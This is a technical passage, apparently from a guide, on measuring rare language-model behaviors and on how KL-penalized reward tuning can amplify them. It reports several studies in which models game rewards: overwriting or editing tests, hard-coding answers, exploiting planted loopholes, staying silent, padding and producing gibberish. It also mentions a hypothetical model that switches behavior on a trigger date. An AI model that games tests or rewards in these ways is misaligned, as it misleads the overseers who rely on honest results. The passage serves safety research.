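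Sampling settings can hide a behavior completely. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values below 1 favor tokens that are already likely. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, a temperature of 0.6 reduces the rarer one to about 1 in 2,100. Wu and colleagues sampled at this temperature and with top-p, so a behavior missing from their samples could be much more common in the model's full distribution. The amplification bound applies to the distribution in the KL term, normally the full softmax at temperature 1, so the samples should come from that distribution.

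A single output at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, provides almost no information about rare behavior. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests at temperature zero. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

The test for the behavior needs checking against the way the reference model usually formats its output. Wu and colleagues evaluated models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles, and found that the untuned model often wrote fractions, spaces or multiplication signs in a form the checker rejected. The tuned model had trained on these puzzles and generally used the expected form. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction because otherwise some of the apparent gain in ability would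 have been a gain in formatting.

False alarms limit how small a probability a test can measure. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, a behavior with probability 10^-6 will seem to have probability of about 10^-4. At such low rates, someone has to read the flagged answers to find out which ones really show the behavior.

### Count hits in ordinary samples

After n independent samples without a hit, the 95% upper limit on a behavior's probability is the value of p at which the chance of missing every time, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

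upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Wu and colleagues calculate that a behavior absent from 8,192 samples could still have a probability of up to 3.7 × 10^-4, which means its surprisal is at least 7.9 nats. Ten times as many samples without the behavior would raise this minimum by only 2.3 nats. Even a billion such samples would raise it to 19.6 nats, slightly less than the 20 nats of amplification that a 0/1 reward allows at β = 0.05.

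Small samples can mislead even on ordinary tasks. On Reasoning Gym's dice puzzles, DeepSeek-1.5B solved none of the puzzles with up to four attempts at each. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle it solved 54% of them at least once, and with 8,192 it solved them all. Its tuned successor, ProRL, solved 18% on the first attempt. Someone who had given the original model only four attempts per puzzle could have wrongly concluded that tuning created a new ability.

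Sampling across many prompts limits only the average probability of the behavior. If a model answers 8,192 different prompts once each without showing the behavior, the average may still be 3.7 × 10^-4, which could mean that three in every 8,192 prompts produce the behavior every time. The tilt acts on each prompt separately, so a low average doesn't limit the behavior's probability on those three prompts.

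When the behavior appears in the samples, its frequency is the estimate, and about 100 occurrences give a standard error of 10% of that estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this takes around 10^11 samples for a behavior with probability 10^-9.

### Score a known text

If one can write down an example of the behavior, the example's probability can be computed without sampling, by running the prompt and the example through the reference model and adding up the log-probabilities of the example's tokens. The sum is the exact log-probability of that token sequence, however improbable it is. It covers every output that begins with the example, unless the end marker is included, in which case it covers only that exact output. Omitting the end marker is more useful if nothing that follows the example can undo the behavior.

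The score is only a lower bound on the probability of the behavior as a whole, because other texts may show that behavior too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, relied on such scores for most of their experiments on dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They note that scoring a fixed sentence leaves out equally correct instructions in a different word order. A high score can therefore show that a behavior is within reach, but a behavior with a low score may be within reach too, as in the earlier example of one with 10^40 wordings.

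Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a single telling keyword, given the harmful sentence up to that point. This probability is much higher because it leaves out how unlikely the model is to produce the text before the keyword. It is useful when an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer, but it is no longer a lower bound on the probability of the behavior from the prompt alone.

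When the behavior is the appearance of a single token, Yang and colleagues describe a much better method. They draw ordinary samples from the model and, at every step before the token first appears, record the probability the model gives it. The expected sum of these probabilities over a sample is exactly the probability that the token appears anywhere in the text, because each term is the chance that the token first appears at that step, given the text so far. Every sample therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. In tests on 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the rarest events had probabilities near 10^-9, and the standard error for them was about 0.7%.

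This method can also give an upper limit on the probability of a more complicated behavior, if the behavior requires a particular token. If an agent can delete a database only by issuing one specific command, the deletion can't be more probable than the command. But few behaviors depend on a single token, and the limit is invalid if a synonym has been overlooked.

### Sample from a model that misbehaves more often

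Importance sampling estimates a rare event by sampling from a different model, the proposal q, that produces it more often, and then correcting for the difference. Each hit counts as π0(y)/q(y) instead of 1:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of π0(y)/q(y) over all hits

If q makes an output a million times as likely, each appearance of it counts a millionth as much. The weighted average is unbiased for any q that gives a positive probability to every text in the event. The best q is the reference model conditional on the behavior, because every sample then has the same weight. Sampling from that distribution exactly would require solving the original problem first, so practical methods approximate it.

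Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by activation steering. They average the network's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add the difference to the activations while the model writes. To keep the steered model close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after some number of tokens. They choose the settings by searching on a subset of the requests. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10^-4. They drew 10,000 direct samples per request, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy below 10^-4.

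Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of even rarer behaviors by changing the weights of a copy of the model. Their training objective has the same form as J: it rewards the copy for approaching the behavior and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the original. Because the behavior itself occurs too rarely to learn from, the reward is a substitute signal, such as the average log-probability of a target word. The penalty gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven.

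They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9, in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For single-word events between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting, including the compute used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for a typical event below 10^-7 were accurate to within 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 2.8 nats. The tests used short texts, small models and events with an obvious training signal. Finding such a signal for a behavior like gradual deception over a long task would be a separate research problem.

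The main danger is that the proposal finds one route to the behavior and misses a more common one. Suppose the reference model produces the behavior in English with probability 10^-8 and in French with probability 10^-6. The proposal produces it in English half the time and leaves the French version at 10^-6. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain only English hits, each with weight 2 × 10^-8, for an estimate of 10^-8. The true value is a hundred times higher. The error can't be detected from the sample, because the observed weights are all even. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even weights do not guarantee that the proposal has covered every route.

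An estimator with this fault nearly always gives estimates that are too low, and it is correct on average only because it very occasionally gives an enormous overestimate. The low estimates can lead someone to conclude wrongly that a behavior is out of reach. Building several proposals from different examples, languages and styles reduces this risk.

### Extrapolate from what is common

Some methods estimate how often a rare output occurs across random prompts when each prompt has a fixed output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use small transformers to compare two kinds of method for estimating how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice.

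Two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that lead to the target token. The first uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, then samples tokens with higher estimates more often, treating positions as independent. The second takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the logit.

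The extrapolation methods use only ordinary random inputs. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses it to calculate how often the gap should close. The other splits the network's final internal state into two parts, assumes they vary independently, and recombines them across inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than counting.

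The amplification bound holds the prompt fixed, so their probabilities cannot be used in it directly. They are more relevant to finding the prompts on which a behavior is likely. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that examining a model's internals is more promising than testing it from outside. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples from prompts dated 2026 would never show the abnormal behavior, although a prompt dated 2032 might make it certain.

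*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead applies adaptive rare-event sampling to the activations of trained transformers. It builds on multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through intermediate levels. An event of probability 10^-9 might take nine levels, with a tenth of the attempts at each level reaching the next. This requires a score that measures partial progress, and Yang and colleagues object that many harmful outcomes, such as deleting important data, have no natural score.

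Jones and colleagues also extrapolate across prompts, but keep the output random. They estimate the behavior's probability separately for each of several hundred prompts, then predict the highest probability among many more. In terms of surprisal, they assume that the lowest value among n prompts falls as a power of n, and they estimate the exponent from the ten prompts in the sample with the lowest surprisal. If the lowest surprisal is typically 20 nats among 100 prompts and 16 among 1,000, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.8. Among 100,000 prompts it should be about 10.2 nats, a probability of 3.6 × 10^-5. The bound allows the highest probability after tuning on the prompt with the lowest surprisal, so that surprisal is the number to compare with Δ/β.

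They tested forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000, using Claude models and scores for fixed harmful sentences. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 3.9 nats. A smaller test, which sampled answers and searched them for keywords, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, 100 to 500 answers per prompt can detect only fairly common behavior. All these forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and that assumption fails if users adapt their requests to the model.

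### Compare the estimate with Δ/β

A behavior with a true probability of 10^-5 has a 92% chance of never appearing in 8,192 samples. Suppose a developer draws that many, never sees the behavior, and then tunes with Δ/β = 12, using a reward function that gives the behavior the top score and everything else the lowest. The odds of the behavior rise from 10^-5 to 1.63, so the tilted optimum produces it 62% of the time.

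The table applies the odds form to the 95% limit after 8,192 misses. Its last column gives the number of misses needed to bound the behavior's probability after tuning at 1%, whatever the reward function favors.

| Δ/β in nats | Highest probability after tuning, given 8,192 misses | Misses needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 44,000 |
| 8 | 52% | 880,000 |
| 12 | 98.4% | 48 million |
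| 20 | 99.999% | 140 billion |

With a strong penalty, a few thousand samples without the behavior are good evidence that it will stay rare under the tilted optimum. But the behavior could still become the usual output if the penalty allows more than about 8 nats of amplification, and most of the published penalties discussed earlier allow 20 or more.

A rare-event estimate can support a tighter bound than direct sampling, provided we raise the estimated probability to allow for error. Suppose importance sampling puts a behavior's probability at 10^-9, or 20.7 nats of surprisal. Subtracting 2.8 nats for the error that Yang and colleagues measured leaves 17.9. At Δ/β = 12, the behavior can reach at most about 0.3% of outputs. Direct sampling would need more than 100 million outputs without the behavior to support the same conclusion. At Δ/β = 20, the limit rises to nearly 90%.

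## Decide whether a reward exploit was already within reach

Most rare behaviors gain little from reward tuning, because the reward doesn't favor them. A reward exploit scores high by definition, so tuning can amplify it by nearly as much as the penalty allows. Whether it was already within reach therefore depends on how rare it was before tuning. Its surprisal under the reference model is roughly the number of nats by which tuning must raise its log-probability to make it the usual output. Comparing this surprisal with Δ/β sorts exploits into three classes.

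| Class | Cost under the reference model | How a developer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Common already | Less than about 8 nats | It turns up in a few thousand ordinary samples |
| Rare but cheap | More than 8 nats, less than Δ/β | Ordinary samples usually miss it, but importance sampling or scoring a known example may reveal it |
| Out of reach | More than Δ/β − log δ | The same methods, with a margin for error |

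As before, δ is the probability below which a behavior no longer matters. If an exploit's negative log probability before tuning is between Δ/β and Δ/β − log δ, the exploit cannot dominate the model's outputs, but its probability may still exceed δ. Lowering the penalty β can allow the same exploit to dominate. With a 0/1 reward, an exploit with a negative log probability of 15 nats can reach at most 0.7% of outputs at β = 0.1, but more than 99% at β = 0.05.

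Honest answers that earn the same reward as an exploit also limit how common tuning can make it. Suppose the reference model exploits an automatic check with probability q and passes it honestly with probability s. The tilt preserves the relative odds of outputs with equal reward, so the exploit's share of outputs under the tilted optimum cannot exceed q/(q + s), however weak the penalty. With q at 0.1%, the limit is about 0.2% if s is 50%, but about 91% if the problem is so hard that s is only 0.01%. The limit does not apply to an exploit that scores higher than every honest answer.

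### Exploits that turn up in ordinary samples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which cheating is easy both to do and to detect. The model must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It returns two Python files, one with the problem and its expression and the other with the test, and it can change anything in either. The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes, plus a basic formatting term. A separate check, not used in training, compares the expression with the original problem. An answer that passes the test but fails this check is an exploit.

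Only two of the eight open models trained directly on this reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a step that many developers use. Before reward tuning, they trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test. They kept every solution that passed its test, so about 1.2% of the imitation data, or some 190 examples, showed cheating. After imitation training, the models still cheated in almost none of their answers. But reward tuning then raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploit rate to 96.3% at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1. Qwen3-8B rose to a similar level, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

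If the imitating model had copied the 1.2% rate exactly, the exploit's negative log-probability would have been 4.4 nats. Raising that rate to 85% adds 6.1 nats to the log-odds, which a 0/1 reward can do only if β is below about 0.16. Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so the Δ/β of their runs is unknown.

The clearest evidence that the imitation data put the exploit within reach comes from a run that removed the cheating examples from that data and changed nothing else. The loophole was still open and using it was still rewarded, but exploits stayed near zero throughout reward tuning. The model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other countermeasure tested.

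The imitation data also influenced which exploit became dominant. In practically all its exploits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the test, as in the imitation examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained without such examples, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute and never modified the test. Both exploits earn the same reward, so under the tilted optimum, whichever was more common in the reference model would remain more common.

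However, the honest success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell as its exploits spread. The tilted optimum does not predict this, because an honest solution earns as much reward as an exploit, apart from the formatting term, and so should not become rarer as the penalty weakens. One reason is probably that the network uses the same weights for every problem. Overwriting the test works the same way on every problem, while each honest solution is different, so rewarding an exploit on one problem makes exploits more likely on all of them.

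Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Raising the share from 5% to 20% increases the log-odds of cheating in the data by 1.6 nats. A tilt that multiplied the odds by a constant would preserve this gap. In Qwen2.5-3B, exploits leveled off at about 19% with 5% contamination and at 45% to 52% with higher contamination, which is close to what a constant factor would produce. In Llama-3.2-3B, every version ended near 80%, and contamination changed only how soon it got there.

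To see whether the habit carried over, they tested three models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Another language model checked every solution that passed the visible tests for signs of cheating, such as hard-coded answers. The cheating rate rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after imitation and reward tuning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after imitation and reached 17% after reward tuning. The log-odds of cheating rose by 1.9 to 3.0 nats across the three models. The tilted optimum predicts none of these increases, because training gave no reward on HumanEval problems.

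Larger models also exploit loopholes without any training on the task. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's source code, and recorded whether models used them. Across twelve models and four kinds of loophole, models used the loophole in an average of 17.2% of three-game sessions, which corresponds to only 1.8 nats (−ln 0.172). They exploited the planted bug in 34.8% of sessions but tampered with an opponent's instructions in 3.8%. Each model played only five sessions per game, so a model with a true rate of a few percent could still have a reported rate of 0%.

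In separate tests, Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. Difficulty thus affects the limit q/(q + s) by lowering s, and may also affect it by raising q.

### A silence that costs about 20 nats

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tuned a model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote the student's lines, and untuned Mixtral also served as the reference model for the teacher. A small classifier rated the sentiment of each student line from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Rewards added up over the conversation, which ended at 256 tokens, so the teacher could also earn more by fitting in more student lines.

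Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty coefficient but could not find a value that worked. A weak penalty no longer restrained the teacher once it discovered a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it kept it from learning anything. They therefore built the network so that the KL divergence of a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They ran four experiments with a limit of 10 nats and three with 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

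With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce no text. The student then produced none either, and the classifier gave each empty line a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty lines. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or ensure that the student produced no text, but it still used almost all 10 nats to move toward empty output and partly succeeded.

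A long silence can have low total surprisal (negative log probability) under the reference model because nearly all of it comes from the first few turns. A language model predicts each line from the lines before it, so after a few empty turns it assigns a high probability to another. Suppose the reference model gives the first empty turn a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, the third 1 in 2, and each later one 98%. The first three turns add 9.9 nats of surprisal, and the next fifty together add only one more. By contrast, a habit that the context doesn't reinforce, such as one odd word in every line, would add the same amount each time.

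For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. When they retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, drift per token fell by half. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

The silence came with lower ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo. When it compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untuned teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher 82.3% of the time.

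If a tuned model always shows a behavior, its KL divergence from the reference model is at least the behavior's surprisal under the reference model. So if a tuned model is always silent and stays within a 20-nat KL budget, the reference model's probability of silence was at least about 2 × 10^-9. Silence that rare would probably not appear in a few thousand ordinary conversations with the reference model, but a reward gap of 1 could make it common at β = 0.05.

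### A bound relative to the model is not a bound relative to people

Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that a tuned model can stay close to its reference model without staying close to the people the reference model imitates. Developers often choose a reference model because it imitates people they trust, and hope that staying close to it will keep the tuned model close to those people too. Suppose the people never insult anyone, the reference model insults someone in 1% of its replies, and tuning changes nothing. The divergence of the people from the reference model is about 0.01 nats and the divergence of the tuned model from the reference model is zero, but the divergence of the tuned model from the people is infinite.

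They think their experiment shows such a gap. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's worries with silence. If they are right, the tuned teacher was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the model's training data.

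That inference is less secure than it looks. The figure of 1 in 22,000 holds only if the tuned model always shows the behavior. If it does so half the time, 10 nats are compatible with a reference probability as low as 5 × 10^-10. Mixtral may also have learned from blank forms and broken transcripts in web text that one empty turn tends to follow another.

The theorem in the same paper explains why a gap would exist even with an ideal imitator. This imitator gives weight to every program that could have produced the human behavior it has observed, with more weight on shorter programs. We can take any program that predicts people well and add an instruction to stop imitating them and maximize the reward once a certain event first happens. Until then, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of earlier data can favor the original, and the new program loses weight only for being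 longer.

The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to the reward-maximizing behavior, even if people would never behave that way. If the addition takes 30 bits, switching to that behavior after the event adds at most 30 × log 2, or about 21 nats, of KL divergence from the imitator. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still true bound. The addition is short when the event, the reward function and the target level of reward all have short descriptions.

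More training data hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A tuned model can also imitate the reference model until such an event occurs, using none of its KL budget before then.

No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, since nobody can compute one. The experiment also does not test part of the argument. The theorem relies on nearly optimal behavior having a short description, but silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only to have confirmed that tuning amplifies simple behaviors that an imitator has not ruled out. They suggest that this amplification helps explain overoptimization, in which true quality declines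 as the training reward rises.

The amplification bound must therefore use the model's own probability for π0(E). Suppose people do something once in 10^12 conversations, but a model unsure about an unfamiliar situation gives it a probability of 10^-5. A developer who used the human frequency would overestimate the increase in log-probability needed to make the behavior common by 16 nats.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model as a remedy. It would keep every hypothesis about the people that is reasonably plausible given the data, and assign each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If one of these hypotheses is true, no action is more probable under the reference model than it is for the people, so a KL budget relative to the model also holds relative to the people. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability would go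 to asking a person for help.

This guarantee requires someone to be available to answer requests, although in theory these become rare over time. Ruling out radically inhuman behavior could also rule out some superhuman performance. The largest obstacle is that no one knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues say that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

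### A string that no ordinary penalty would make common

An exploit found by searching may be far harder for tuning to reach than one found by sampling. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for text that the Starling 7B-alpha reward model would overrate. They used a faster version of an algorithm originally developed by others to find strings that defeat chatbots' safety training. It repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds on a sequence of 133 tokens, their best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from Llama 2-chat. The string's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was −1,339.7.

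That is about 10.1 nats per token. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so picking each token uniformly at random would give any string 10.4 nats per token. The string is therefore almost as improbable as random text.

The Jensen form of the bound shows which penalties could make it matter:

log π*(y) ≤ −1,339.7 + (2.2377 − 0.3329)/β

The right-hand side reaches zero at β = 1.9048/1,339.7, or about 0.0014. At β = 0.05, tuning can add at most 38 nats, which leaves the log-probability near −1,302. At that β, the string would need a reward of about 67 to become common.

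Even 0.0014 is too high a threshold for β, because the string must also overtake ordinary text that scores well. Suppose the best one in a million of Llama's outputs score 1.5. The string is 1,326 nats less likely than those outputs as a group, so it can overtake them only when its extra reward divided by β exceeds 1,326, which happens below β = 0.0006. If one in a million outputs scores above 2.24, the string never overtakes them.

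Kwa and colleagues illustrate how little reward the string adds for its KL divergence with a policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The policy's KL divergence from Llama is about 13.35 nats, but its average reward is only 0.019 higher. (They print 0.026, apparently because they added the two rewards instead of subtracting them.) With the same divergence, a policy could always give answers whose reward is in the top 1 in about 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

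But that is for one string, and reaching any string in the class of similar ones may take far fewer nats. There are about e^1380 possible sequences of 133 tokens. If e^1320 of them scored as high as this one and were about as probable, reaching one of them would take only 20 nats. They would make up one sequence in 10^26, far too few for Kwa and colleagues to have noticed when they scored 30,000 random sequences. Their search also aimed only for a high score, so the string it found need not be the most probable one with that score. Showing that this kind of exploit is out of reach would require estimating the probability of the whole class, or searching for strings with both high reward and high probability.

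### Does the starting rate predict the outcome?

An exploit's starting rate limits whether it can take over under the tilted optimum. A developer may also want to know when it will take over in a real run, and the evidence is mixed on whether the starting rate predicts this.

The rate was informative in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a study by Prime Intellect, a company that provides reinforcement learning tools. The study trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest. A hidden part of the reward was for using one particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The first, second and fourth columns below come from the study. The other two are calculated from them, assuming 128 stories per step.

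| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Expected stories with the word per step | Steps to reach 50% | Rise in log-odds per step, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

For the two most common words, training raised the log-odds at the same average speed, as if each step lowered β a little and moved the model along the series of tilted optima. The time to reach 50% was then proportional to the starting log-odds. The log-odds of rarer words rose more slowly. For example, most early batches had no story with "Tuesday" to reinforce.

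Prime Intellect concludes that exploits have no "rarity floor", meaning that rare ones emerge slowly but are not impossible. But the rarest word required only 6.4 nats, so the study supports this claim only for exploits that are already common. All the frequencies are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in one of 640 sampled stories and "copper" in two. With so few occurrences, the order of the rarest words is uncertain.

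The study also shows that the starting rate alone doesn't predict how quickly an exploit spreads. In another set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver", and only the official task changed. The word took 38 steps to reach 50% of outputs when the official task was nearly impossible, and 77 when the model could steadily improve at it.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites this work and examines the question on a much larger scale, using 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. One loophole let the model write the function that tested its own solution. The other let it earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to example tests in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits.

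In these runs, a model that cheated more at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that cheated less. The time of onset also varied between runs from the same starting model, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem could make onset earlier because each step is more likely to include the exploit. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of using the exploit, a step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of including it at least once, and a step with 1,024 answers has a 64% chance.

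The order of problems matters because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. If one of 16 answers is an exploit and the other 15 fail, the exploit's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, so training strongly reinforces it. If the other 15 are honest solutions, all 16 earn the same reward and the exploit isn't reinforced. Exploitation began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions remain to compete with the exploits.

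The loophole with visible examples shows another way that rates can mislead. At the start, most answers that passed only the example tests were ordinary faulty programs, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Both received the same reward, so the tilted optimum would have kept the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A trick that works on many problems, such as hard-coding or overwriting the test in *Countdown-Code*, can spread in a way that the formula for a single prompt doesn't capture.

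Chance also has a large effect on onset. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training setup to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same setup, their predictions were off by 23.5% on average. Their simulator, SimHack, had an error of 11.3%. It tracks the probabilities of honest, exploitative and other answers to each problem, and learns from ten runs of the smaller model how rewarding one answer changes the probabilities of the others. It ranked eight setups for the larger model by onset with a correlation of 0.85. All setups drew on the same pool of problems, so these results do not show that SimHack would work on a new task or loophole.

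The two studies are compatible. Prime Intellect compared words with different starting rates on the same model and task, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different models and training setups. A rarer exploit should take longer to learn, all else being equal, but changes in the setup can easily outweigh a difference of a few nats in starting log-probability. Differences between model families may matter too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

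None of this tests whether a strong penalty keeps a very unlikely exploit out of reach. The reward in the SimHack runs has a range of 3.5, and β was usually 0.001 and at most 0.01, so Δ/β was at least 350 nats and usually 3,500. Any exploit the models had a realistic chance of sampling would need far fewer nats than that to become common. In those runs, the starting rate could affect how soon cheating became dominant, but the penalty did not usefully limit how common it could become.

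## Recognize text produced by too weak a penalty

Under the tilted optimum, how small β must be for an exploit to displace good answers depends on how much extra reward the exploit earns and how rare it is under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability s and an exploit with probability q. All good answers earn the same reward, and every exploit earns A more. Then

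odds of an exploit against a good answer = (q/s) × exp(A/β)

Exploits outnumber good answers once A exceeds β × log(s/q), so the switching point is

β = A / log(s/q)

If A = 2, q = 10^-9, and nearly all other outputs are good, the switch comes at β = 2/ln(10^9) ≈ 2/20.7, or about 0.097.

| β | Share of exploits under the tilted optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002% |
| 0.12 | 1.7% |
| 0.11 | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
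| 0.09 | 82% |
| 0.08 | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | All but about 4 in a billion |

The switch is more sudden for rarer exploits. At the switching point, A/β equals log(s/q), so cutting β by 1% raises the exploit's log-odds by about 1% of its surprisal. In this example, that is 0.2 nats, which moves the exploit's share from 50% to 55%. For an exploit with a surprisal of 1,000 nats, the same cut adds 10 nats and moves the share from 50% to 99.995%.

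Real outputs fall into more than two classes. The log of a class's weight under the tilt is r/β minus its surprisal, so the class with the highest value dominates. Suppose padded answers score 1 more than ordinary good ones and have a surprisal of 5 nats, the exploit above scores 2 more at 20.7 nats, and a meaningless string scores 3 more at 1,000 nats. As β falls, padding starts to dominate at β = 0.2. The exploit must then outweigh padding instead of good answers, so it dominates only once β falls below (2 − 1)/(20.7 − 5), or 0.064. The string dominates below about 0.001.

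As β falls, each class of text that comes to dominate the output has a higher reward and a lower reference probability than the one before it. As β approaches zero, surprisal stops mattering and the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring text, however improbable it was under the reference model. Gibberish, the easiest failure to notice, therefore tends to appear last.

### From flattery to gibberish

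The table lists four kinds of bad text and an assumption about how the reference model treats each one. The last column gives the switching point if that kind of text's reward is 1 higher than an ordinary good answer's.

| Kind of text | Assumption about the reference model | Surprisal in nats | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | It opens 5% of its replies with praise for the user | 3.0 | 0.34 |
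| Padding | It has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, and padding adds 500 tokens | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Repeated phrase | The first repeat has probability 1 in 3,000, the second 1 in 10, and each of the next fifty 98% | 11.3 | 0.088 |
| Incoherent text | It gives each of 100 tokens a surprisal of 10 nats | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Tuning with no penalty is well known to produce incoherent text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned versions of GPT-2 to continue passages from novels. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's log-odds that the text was a positive review. Log-odds have no upper limit, and the researchers warn that maximizing this reward without a constraint leads to incoherent continuations.

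More recently, Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math, using another language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty, the smaller model filled its output with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. For the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, training without the penalty lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with it raised accuracy to 55.5%.

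Ackermann and colleagues don't report how probable the brackets and tags were before tuning. The brackets and tags can't have been nearly as improbable as the random-looking string that Kwa and colleagues found by search, because the model had to write early versions of them itself before training could reinforce them. A real training run can reach improbable text in small steps, each of which makes the next more likely.

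Repetition within one answer incurs a smaller penalty than incoherence because each repeat makes the next more likely, as with the silent teacher's empty turns. *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the online textbook RLHF Book lists repeating rare tokens as a typical way to game a reward model, when those tokens happen to trigger a flaw that training left in the model.

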